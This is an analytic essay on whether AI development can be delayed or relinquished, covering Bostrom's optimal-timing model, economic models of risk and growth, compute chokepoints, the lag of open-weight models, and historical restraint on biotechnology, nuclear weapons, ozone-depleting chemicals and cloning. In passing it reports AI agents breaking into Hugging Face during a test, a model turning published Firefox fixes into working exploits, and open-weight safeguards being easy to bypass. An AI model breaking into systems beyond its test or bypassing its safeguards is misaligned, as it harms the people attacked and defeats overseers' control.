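Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He estimates that people now have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1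 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent limit is based on valuing one life of 1,400 years as much as 35 lives of 40 years. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. When he lets extra years gradually lose value, using a rate from health economics, the best delays become longer. But with lifespans fixed at 40 and 1,400 years, that rate lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

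Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk over time and asks how long to wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay further, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

These short delays depend partly on a simplification. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies each year before superintelligence arrives. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, far fewer people would die during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then cuts the risk by 2 points. If *c* is 2.5 percent, the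 break-even cut is slightly larger than that, so developers should go ahead. If *c* is 0.8 percent, the break-even cut is only about 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for nearly ten years, until the risk is about 7 percent. The actual wait would be somewhat shorter, because more of today's people would die each year as they aged.

If future generations also count, the loss from a delay is almost nothing by comparison. Suppose a good outcome would last a million years, each equally valuable. A one-year delay loses a millionth of the outcome's value, so with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best on this view. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said that he would not necessarily endorse counting only existing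 people, but that doing so could be one part of a more plausible view.

Concern for the future can also justify taking more risk. When Jones gives future people nearly as much weight as present ones and assumes that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises above 90 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. But in his model the death rate never halves without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve it in a century or two, forgoing AI would deprive a few generations of some years of life, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations from living at all.

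A government can act without settling this dispute. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case based on distant generations would justify sacrifices by people alive today that are too extreme for a democracy. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. People alive today also disagree about their own interests. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, sees the race towards superintelligence as a threat to his own chances of reaching 65. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom, he calls the case for going faster abhorrent in present circumstances.

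### Does waiting make AI safer?

A delay improves safety only if people learn something during it and act on what they learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back.

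In an example with invented numbers, a sector produces 100 a year with its old methods and 110 with AI. People think there is a 10 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it has about a 10 percent chance of striking in any given year. If it struck, the sector would have an even chance of being unable to stop using AI, at a total cost of 4,000. A year of use therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 4,000, or 20, which is twice the gain of 10, so the sector should wait. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. After about seven and a half years, people would put the chance at 5 percent, the expected cost would be down to 10, and the sector could start using AI.

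Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should adopt the technology sooner, so it spreads slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that when the possible damage is large, it can be better to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm if people misuse it, and missing the first few years matters little when the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

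Their result depends on people learning about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. That is plausible for harms that researchers can find by testing, such as help with cyberattacks, but less so for mass unemployment, which might not appear until many firms had adopted AI. If people can learn about a harm only from use, they would learn nothing about it during a general halt.

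The technology also keeps improving in the model while the sectors wait, so the result supports limiting where firms use AI more than it supports halting research. Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where those are impossible, a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. This ban is much closer to the narrow limits that Kurzweil accepted than to giving up the whole field.

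Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have the dangerous system itself, because until then they can study only weaker ones. They could then test it under controlled conditions and even use it to help with safety research. He expects very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown. He therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before releasing it, or being "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

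A pause that late might not hold, because rivals in the RAND model may start racing once they believe artificial general intelligence is near. The developer would also have to recognise that its system had become dangerous before the system could do serious harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so a system kept inside the laboratory is not necessarily harmless. If a late pause is unlikely to hold, an earlier one may be worth more than Bostrom's model implies, even though researchers would learn less from it.

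### When going faster could be safer

Slowing down can also add to the danger by exposing people to it for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish the risk of having a technology from the risk of developing it. Nuclear weapons can lead to war in any year they exist, whereas an experiment may be dangerous only when someone performs it.

How speed affects the total risk depends on where the risk comes from, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the world needs 100 years to get through a dangerous period, and each year carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.5 percent. At double the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to 4.9 percent. But if the danger comes from 100 experiments, each with a 0.1 percent risk, the total is 9.5 percent at either speed. If haste also doubles the risk of each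 experiment, going faster raises the total to 18 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one can afford to restrict it. Growth may therefore raise the danger at first and lower it later, much as some economists think pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. If growth stops while any danger remains, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

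In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, the benefit of speed is small. They assume that the risk to civilisation is about 0.1 percent a year today and that civilisation has a 65 percent chance of surviving all future dangers. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may easily be high.

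In the 2024 paper, the effect of policy depends on governments balancing safety against consumption as well as possible. If safety rules improve at their own pace while the technology speeds up, faster growth can instead make a catastrophe certain, as one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples shows. They also say that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, and that they favour measures aimed at particular dangers as long as these do little to slow progress in general. Their argument therefore counts heavily against giving up technological progress as a whole, which Kurzweil called suicide, but less against a pause in training frontier models, because much of the danger there comes from building each new system. Even so, such a pause would mean living longer with the dangerous systems that already exist.

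A pause could also fail to improve safety. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, developers could make a sudden and more dangerous leap when it resumed. The stored-up progress that would let the world recover its lost income would also leave less time to test each new system. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. He thinks a pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to each other. In 2026 people could roughly estimate the cost of delay, but nobody had measured how likely these effects were or how much a year of waiting would reduce the danger.

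## Why is scattered research hard to stop?

A joint slowdown works only if nearly everyone who could do the research takes part. Kurzweil thought this was impossible for nanotechnology because too many separate projects were pursuing it.

His argument is strong for cheap research that many people expect to be important, but weaker for work that needs something scarce. Although thousands of groups do AI research, only about eight developers had models at or near the frontier in the summer of 2026. A government would find it far easier to slow those eight than to stop everyone else. However, other groups catch up, and each one that does is another that might refuse to stop.

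### Independent discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at nearly the same time. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. Even keeping a discovery secret may not prevent others from making it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, but other scientists made them again.

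If Merton is right, a scientist who gives up a promising idea mostly leaves it for someone else to find. But he cautioned that historians rarely know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem, only who solved it, so nobody knows how many researchers a discovery takes. If funders supported only one or two teams, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable". Merton wanted funders to tolerate duplicated work, but someone who wants to delay a discovery could use the same reasoning to argue for funding fewer teams.

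A list of famous coincidences also doesn't show how common they are. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed attempts to count them in *How common is independent discovery?* and concluded that another team independently reaches the same result in perhaps 2 to 3 percent of academic research projects. The figure is far lower for patents. If the chance of rediscovery stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, an idea that one team drops has a better than even chance of still being unpublished twenty years later.

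Ideas that look important attract many more researchers. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions to a shared database as a typical group. Clancy calculates that an important idea with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year has only a 12 percent chance of remaining undiscovered after twenty years.

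That calculation assumes that the other researchers carry on. If nine in ten of them stop and the rest are equally able, the annual chance of discovery falls to about 1 percent, and the chance that nobody finds the idea within twenty years rises from 12 percent to 81 percent. So a halt can cause a long delay even if some people ignore it. The Cold War had a similar effect by accident. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had struggled with one problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet mathematician for help around 1990 and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

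Better AI is an obviously valuable goal, so a firm that drops a promising method can expect others to find it soon. The evidence suggests that an obscure but dangerous idea is easier to keep out of circulation, because few people may be looking for it.

### Knowledge that others can reuse

Publishing research makes a technology harder to give up. A government can close a laboratory, but it can't remove a method from every computer that holds a copy of the paper. It also can't delete every copy of an open-weight model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models' safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the copies.

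Having a copy of research is not always enough to use it, though. Merton pointed out that scientists have often overlooked a published finding until someone rediscovered it. The weights of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on an ordinary hard drive. But *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a recommended set-up for running the model needs 64 or more specialised chips.

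Publishing harmless research can also help someone else do harm. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added one gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to control mice by making infected ones infertile, but the altered virus killed mice that normally resist it, including some that the researchers had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but other scientists worried that a similar change could make smallpox deadlier. Nobody on the project was trying to make a weapon, so a rule against weapons research would not have stopped it.

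A more recent example comes from software security. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before the corrected version of the browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing the code lets outsiders check it and publishing the model lets companies run it on their own computers, but attackers can combine the two.

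The same kind of model can also defend against an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards. It used a GLM model instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. This supports Kurzweil's claim that useful and dangerous work share tools. A ban on open-weight models that can carry out cyberattacks would have denied Hugging Face this defence, but it would also have made such models harder for attackers to get.

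Falling costs let more people use whatever others have published. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a finding by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. A project that would have cost $100,000 to run then would cost $2,000 today.

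### The arithmetic of one defector

Suppose several groups agree to stop some dangerous work, and each has a 1 percent chance of continuing anyway. If they decide independently, the chance that all *n* groups stop is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one continues is therefore

1 − 0.99^*n*

| Groups | Chance that at least one continues | Chance each group may have if the total is to stay at 5% |
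|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01% |

With 500 groups instead of 5, each group's chance of defecting would have to be about a hundredth as large to keep the overall risk the same. The risk also grows over time. If each group has a 1 percent chance of defecting every year, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of five groups will defect within ten years.

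The chance of a defection depends heavily on whether the groups act independently. If 100 laboratories obey one government, and there is a 1 percent chance that it abandons the agreement, the chance of a defection from that cause is 1 percent rather than 63 percent. In an intermediate case, relations are calm in nine years out of ten and each of 100 groups has a 0.1 percent chance of defecting, but in the tenth year a crisis raises each group's chance to 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one defection in a given year is only 19 percent. In a crisis, however, several groups would probably defect together.

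How much one defection matters depends on what a single group can do. If 100 laboratories know how to make a dangerous pathogen, one may be enough to cause a disaster. But if one of 100 university departments breaks an agreement not to train frontier models, it still can't afford the computers. The difficulty of restraint therefore depends on how many groups could do the dangerous work, which may be much smaller than the number of groups in the field.

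### The unilateralist's curse

Even a well-meaning and careful group can defect. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will take the action more often than they should, because it takes only one person who wrongly thinks it is a good idea, however many others disagree.

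Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to an auction, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much. Similarly, the person who acts alone has the most favourable opinion of the action, and that opinion is often too favourable. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example, and suggests that a single country might one day alter the climate on its own.

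Suppose five laboratories must each decide whether to publish a method that would do more harm than good. Each studies it honestly but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If any of them can publish alone, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will. With twenty laboratories, the chance is 88 percent. If the five decided by majority vote, the method would be published only if at least three made the same mistake, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent.

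Bostrom and his colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Groups could vote, discuss the decision first or defer to what most others think. Giving every group a veto would make it too easy to block beneficial research. If the method were beneficial and each laboratory had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five would block it.

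This calculation also assumes that the laboratories judge independently. But AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use many of the same tests. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and a vote would be no better than one laboratory's opinion. Real developers also care about more than the common good. Each expects to profit from going ahead, which may bias all of them in the same direction, and a vote would not correct that.

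Even groups that follow the principle sincerely can lose valuable ideas, because some look harmful to most people at first. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes that Bostrom and his colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. This objection seems stronger for ordinary research than for irreversible mistakes, such as publishing the recipe for a pathogen.

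### Who can train a frontier model?

Stopping all AI research would be about as hard as Kurzweil supposed. Students can train small models on a single graphics card, and thinking about a better method requires no special equipment. Frontier training is different because it costs billions of dollars, as Anthropic's accounts show.

In July 2026 Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the eight developers with the best models. Five were American companies or belonged to one: Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The other three, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, were Chinese. If each of the eight had a 1 percent chance of breaking an agreement, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 8 percent. That figure assumes the developers decide independently, which they would not, because the American and Chinese governments could regulate all eight. Each developer's real chance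 of defecting may be much higher than 1 percent, given how much it might gain by racing alone, but the number of developers is not the obstacle.

Developers of frontier AI models also depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips they use for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips. Because frontier training requires these inputs and few companies supply them, they are chokepoints that a government could use to verify compliance with an agreement or enforce it.

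China is building its own supply of AI chips. According to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, from the newsletter AI Central, Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. GLM-5 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index of general ability in February 2026, about 9 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. If the newsletter is right about the chips, a developer can build a strong model without Nvidia, though GLM-5 did not yet match the leading models. A limit that relied on Nvidia alone would therefore miss some developers, and more as Huawei improved.

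Developers can also divide training between several sites, which makes it harder to find. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents, but this took only about one 350th of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Training across distant sites is slower because the computers must keep exchanging results. Spreading out a frontier run would not reduce the number of chips it needs, so records of who bought the chips would be a more reliable way to find it than inspecting buildings.

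### How far behind are open-weight models?

The longer a frontier developer's lead lasts, the longer a slowdown could safely ignore everyone else. Open-weight models show how quickly other people get something comparable. Epoch AI tracks these models' general ability and has a separate index for cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, run their own tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 sets of tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

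| Measurement in 2026 | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, cyberattacks | 6–7 |
| AISI, cyberattacks | 4–7 |
| CAISI, general ability of DeepSeek V4 | 8 |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 |

The gap between the last two rows suggests that open-weight models do better on questions their developers could have seen. The developers may have trained the models on the answers by accident or tuned them for the tests. The private tests have weaknesses too. Testers often run Chinese models through other companies to keep their questions secret, and faults at those companies can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of the supposedly private tests. The real lag in general ability is therefore probably longer than Epoch AI's four months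 but may be shorter than ten.

The lag between open and closed models has changed less than one might expect since early 2025. An open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, but in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 only four months after the OpenAI model it resembled. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was shortest then and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate also rose, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. For cyberattacks, however, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from an earlier six to ten months.

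All these comparisons assume that users can run the best open-weight model, but many can't. According to Mozilla figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the leading closed model scored about 63 on one index. The best open-weight model that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points lower, and the best that fits on a single server scored 10 points lower. A criminal who needs a frontier-level model must therefore find a large cluster of chips or rent access to one, which leaves more traces than downloading a model.

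This kind of spread also depends on a few companies continuing to publish. The research firm RedMonk, whose analysis @IT summarised, found that Chinese developers make nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models. It also found that developers are waiting longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta released Llama 2 and its weights on the same day but has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. If the remaining publishers did the same, the lag would grow even without an agreement.

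Forcing them to do so would be harder. After Kimi K3 appeared, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

### How fast is training getting cheaper?

A group that wants to train its own model, rather than download one, benefits from cheaper chips and from better algorithms, which produce the same ability with less compute. Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. A widely used estimate from 2024 put the gain at about 2.7-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over a decade. Chips improved about 1.4-fold a year, or 32-fold over a decade.

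*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run. For a run of about 10^16 calculations, roughly two billion times smaller than GPT-4's, ten years of better methods may have cut the computation needed only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. Most of the progress came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the switch to the transformer, a design that compares all the words in a passage with one another instead of reading them in order. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

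Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so no agreement could make it secret again. But if the next such improvement also works mainly at large scale, someone may have to train large models to discover how good it is. A slowdown in training the largest models would then delay better methods for everyone, and small laboratories could not fully make up for the delay.

Even the method of measurement is in dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two direct approaches. Researchers can look for newer models that match an older one with less compute, or measure how much better newer models are than older ones that used similar compute. Either approach can go wrong when there are few models to compare. If a model used a fifth of the compute to match one released a month earlier, a careless calculation would extrapolate this to a yearly gain of 5^12, or more than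 200 million-fold.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models suggest that progress at large scale has been much faster than the slow rate. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored 20 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Even if it had only matched GPT-4, the compute needed to reach that score would have fallen by a factor of 1.8 each year. It also scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which was released five months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, though it calls this estimate speculative.

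Part of the difference probably comes from following rather than leading. A follower can skip experiments that others have published, and may train on a stronger model's answers, as American agencies accused Chinese companies of doing.

### How long could the concentration last?

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today, and many more groups could afford $10 million. The cost must fall a hundredfold before those groups can train it. If chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.7-fold, that takes about three and a half years. If methods improve at the slow rate of 1.35-fold, it takes about seven. If a slowdown stopped all progress in methods and only chips improved, it would take about fourteen.

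These figures are for a fixed level of ability. The frontier has stayed limited to a few groups because the leaders keep building larger and more expensive models. An agreement that held the leaders at today's level would let more groups catch up. If the total reached 100 groups, and each had a 1 percent chance of defecting, the chance of at least one defection would rise from 8 percent to 63 percent.

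A six-month pause would be too short for much of this to happen, although some Chinese developers might catch up if they did not take part. Under a limit lasting several years, the parties would have to include new developers as they became capable, or restrict the supply of chips so that fewer did. They would also have to decide whether anyone may publish the weights of a frontier model, because a single release would let people with enough chips use the model without paying to train it.

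## When has restraint held in the past?

Governments and scientists have kept some limits on technology for decades. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Factories have almost stopped making the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a human being. The worst failure was the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke for more than fifteen years.

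In nearly all these cases, people gave up particular weapons, substances or experiments while work in the surrounding field continued. The cases are therefore better evidence about fine-grained relinquishment, which Kurzweil accepted, than about giving up a whole field.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with this recombinant DNA. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can multiply in bacteria.

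About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. They allowed most experiments if the laboratory took enough precautions, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside it, but kept a few of the most dangerous experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made such rules a condition of its grants. ORF Middle East credits the meeting with influencing the American rules on recombinant DNA and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

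No laboratory openly defied the pause, although any good molecular biology laboratory could have carried on and no inspector would have stopped it. Biologists relied on one another for enzymes and bacterial strains, and anyone who ignored the pause would have had trouble publishing the results. Researchers in San Francisco broke the later rules in 1977. Racing to isolate the rat insulin gene, they used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, and the breach became public within months.

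Recombinant DNA became the basis of the biotechnology industry, but the pause delayed only some of the work, for about seven months. Genentech, which opened in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin by 1978. It built the gene from chemicals, which the NIH rules did not cover, while a rival team from Harvard had to take its experiments with natural human DNA to a British military laboratory. NIH began relaxing most of its rules in 1979, as experience suggested that the dangers were small. The biologists gave up little by keeping their promise, and it ended before they had a strong temptation to break it.

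### Biological weapons

While Western biologists were debating these precautions, the Soviet government was preparing to use the same methods for weapons. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but allows research for defence. Almost every country has joined.

Biological weapons were worth little to the countries that gave them up, because they act slowly, depend on the wind and can infect the attacker's own troops. But any country with vaccine factories and trained microbiologists could have kept making them, and the treaty banning them did not provide for inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

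The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug organisation, soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat and military laboratories employed tens of thousands of people and built factories that could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax a year in wartime. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not investigate at the site until the 1990s. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

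Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, so the problem was partly mistrust. Inspections might have exposed the Soviet laboratories and also corrected the Soviet belief about the Americans.

### Did the ban drive the work underground?

Kurzweil predicted that people would continue banned work in secret, without ethics or regulation. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons, and its programme grew after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. But the Soviet army had been working on these weapons in secret since the 1920s, so the treaty did not push open research into hiding. The main change was that the other major powers had stopped their programmes.

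The secret Soviet programme was larger than any open one. The American programme that President Richard Nixon closed in 1969 had employed only a few thousand people. But the Soviet programme's scientific results were modest for its size. Its scientists made strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, but there is little public evidence that they turned their most ambitious designs, such as a virus combining two diseases, into usable weapons. Secrecy was probably one reason, since most scientists knew only part of the project and could not discuss it with outsiders. Soviet genetics had also not recovered from its persecution under Stalin, so an open programme might have struggled as well.

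An open race to build biological weapons would have involved more countries. The United States and Britain had stronger biologists than the Soviet Union, and their discoveries would have helped everyone who read or stole them. Armies would have trained with the weapons, and some governments might have sold them. The treaty probably prevented much of this, even though Iraq and South Africa also ran secret programmes. It had no inspections and failed to stop the Soviet Union, but it may still have left the world with fewer biological weapons than an open race would have.

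Kurzweil also feared that a ban would leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Soviet government did gain something like a monopoly, because Western researchers working on defences did not know what to defend against. Terrorists have been much less successful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo roof in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory that worked on defences, so this danger came from research the treaty allowed.

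The Soviet case therefore supports a narrower claim than Kurzweil's. A rich state can hide a lot of work if nobody has the right to inspect it, but a group without a state's resources may achieve very little in secret.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities in every country under an international authority. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this failure. One is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

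The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, yet most other countries accepted it. The five promised to work towards disarmament, while the rest promised not to build nuclear weapons and got help with civilian nuclear power. A country that gave up the bomb also gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same.

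Nuclear weapons were worth far more to a government than biological ones, because they could deter an invasion and no conventional weapon could replace them. Yet only nine countries have them today, although President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all dropped work that could have led to a bomb, and South Africa dismantled six finished ones. Some of the countries that held back, including South Korea, had American protection, which partly substituted for weapons of their own.

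Breaches are easier to detect with nuclear weapons than with biological ones. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce, and instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries do not divert material from civilian plants. They still missed Iraq's secret programme, which was discovered only after the country's defeat in 1991. Governments then gave the agency wider powers.

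Detecting a breach has not always stopped it. In 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, a member that had enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Governments have relied partly on military force to enforce this limit, which is a drawback to using it as a model for others.

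The limit also did little to hold back the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, and has since fallen to about 12,000.

### Chemicals that destroy ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 cost companies more than most of these limits did, because it ended an existing business. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap and safe gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases would break down the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

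Any chemical company could have kept making CFCs, but members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade them with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries got an extra ten years and money to help them switch. DuPont, the largest producer, at first opposed limits. It earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Every UN member has since joined the treaty, and countries have ended about 99 percent of the production and use of the substances it covers.

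The gases build up in the air, so scientists can detect cheating from another country. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although official production was close to zero. They traced about half of the rise to eastern China using air samples from South Korea and Japan. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019.

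Here too, some people continued in secret, but the extra emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, less than a twentieth of annual world emissions in the late 1980s. Manufacturers are unlikely to rebuild the industry to its old size when they have to hide from inspectors and their customers can legally buy something else.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult's cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and dozens of countries later banned human cloning, though the United States still has no national law against it. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 *Wired*, the magazine that published Joy's essay, repeatedly told its readers that human cloning was coming and that they should get used to it. In the magazine,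 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, compared fear of clones to racism.

Nearly thirty years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, there is no confirmed human clone. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced any evidence. Many fertility clinics have some of the necessary skills, but few people have a reason to pay for a clone, since most couples who cannot conceive have other ways to have a child. The method is also dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in a similar way, they transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy births. Laws and public disgust have discouraged human cloning, but it might have been rare even without them.

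Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants will inherit, could be worth more to parents because it might prevent inherited diseases or, eventually, give children advantages. In 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington agreed that trying it would be irresponsible until it was safe and had broad public support.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Several American scientists knew of his plans beforehand, but none warned the public. Joy wanted scientists to report such breaches even if they suffered greatly for it, but this case suggests that they may not.

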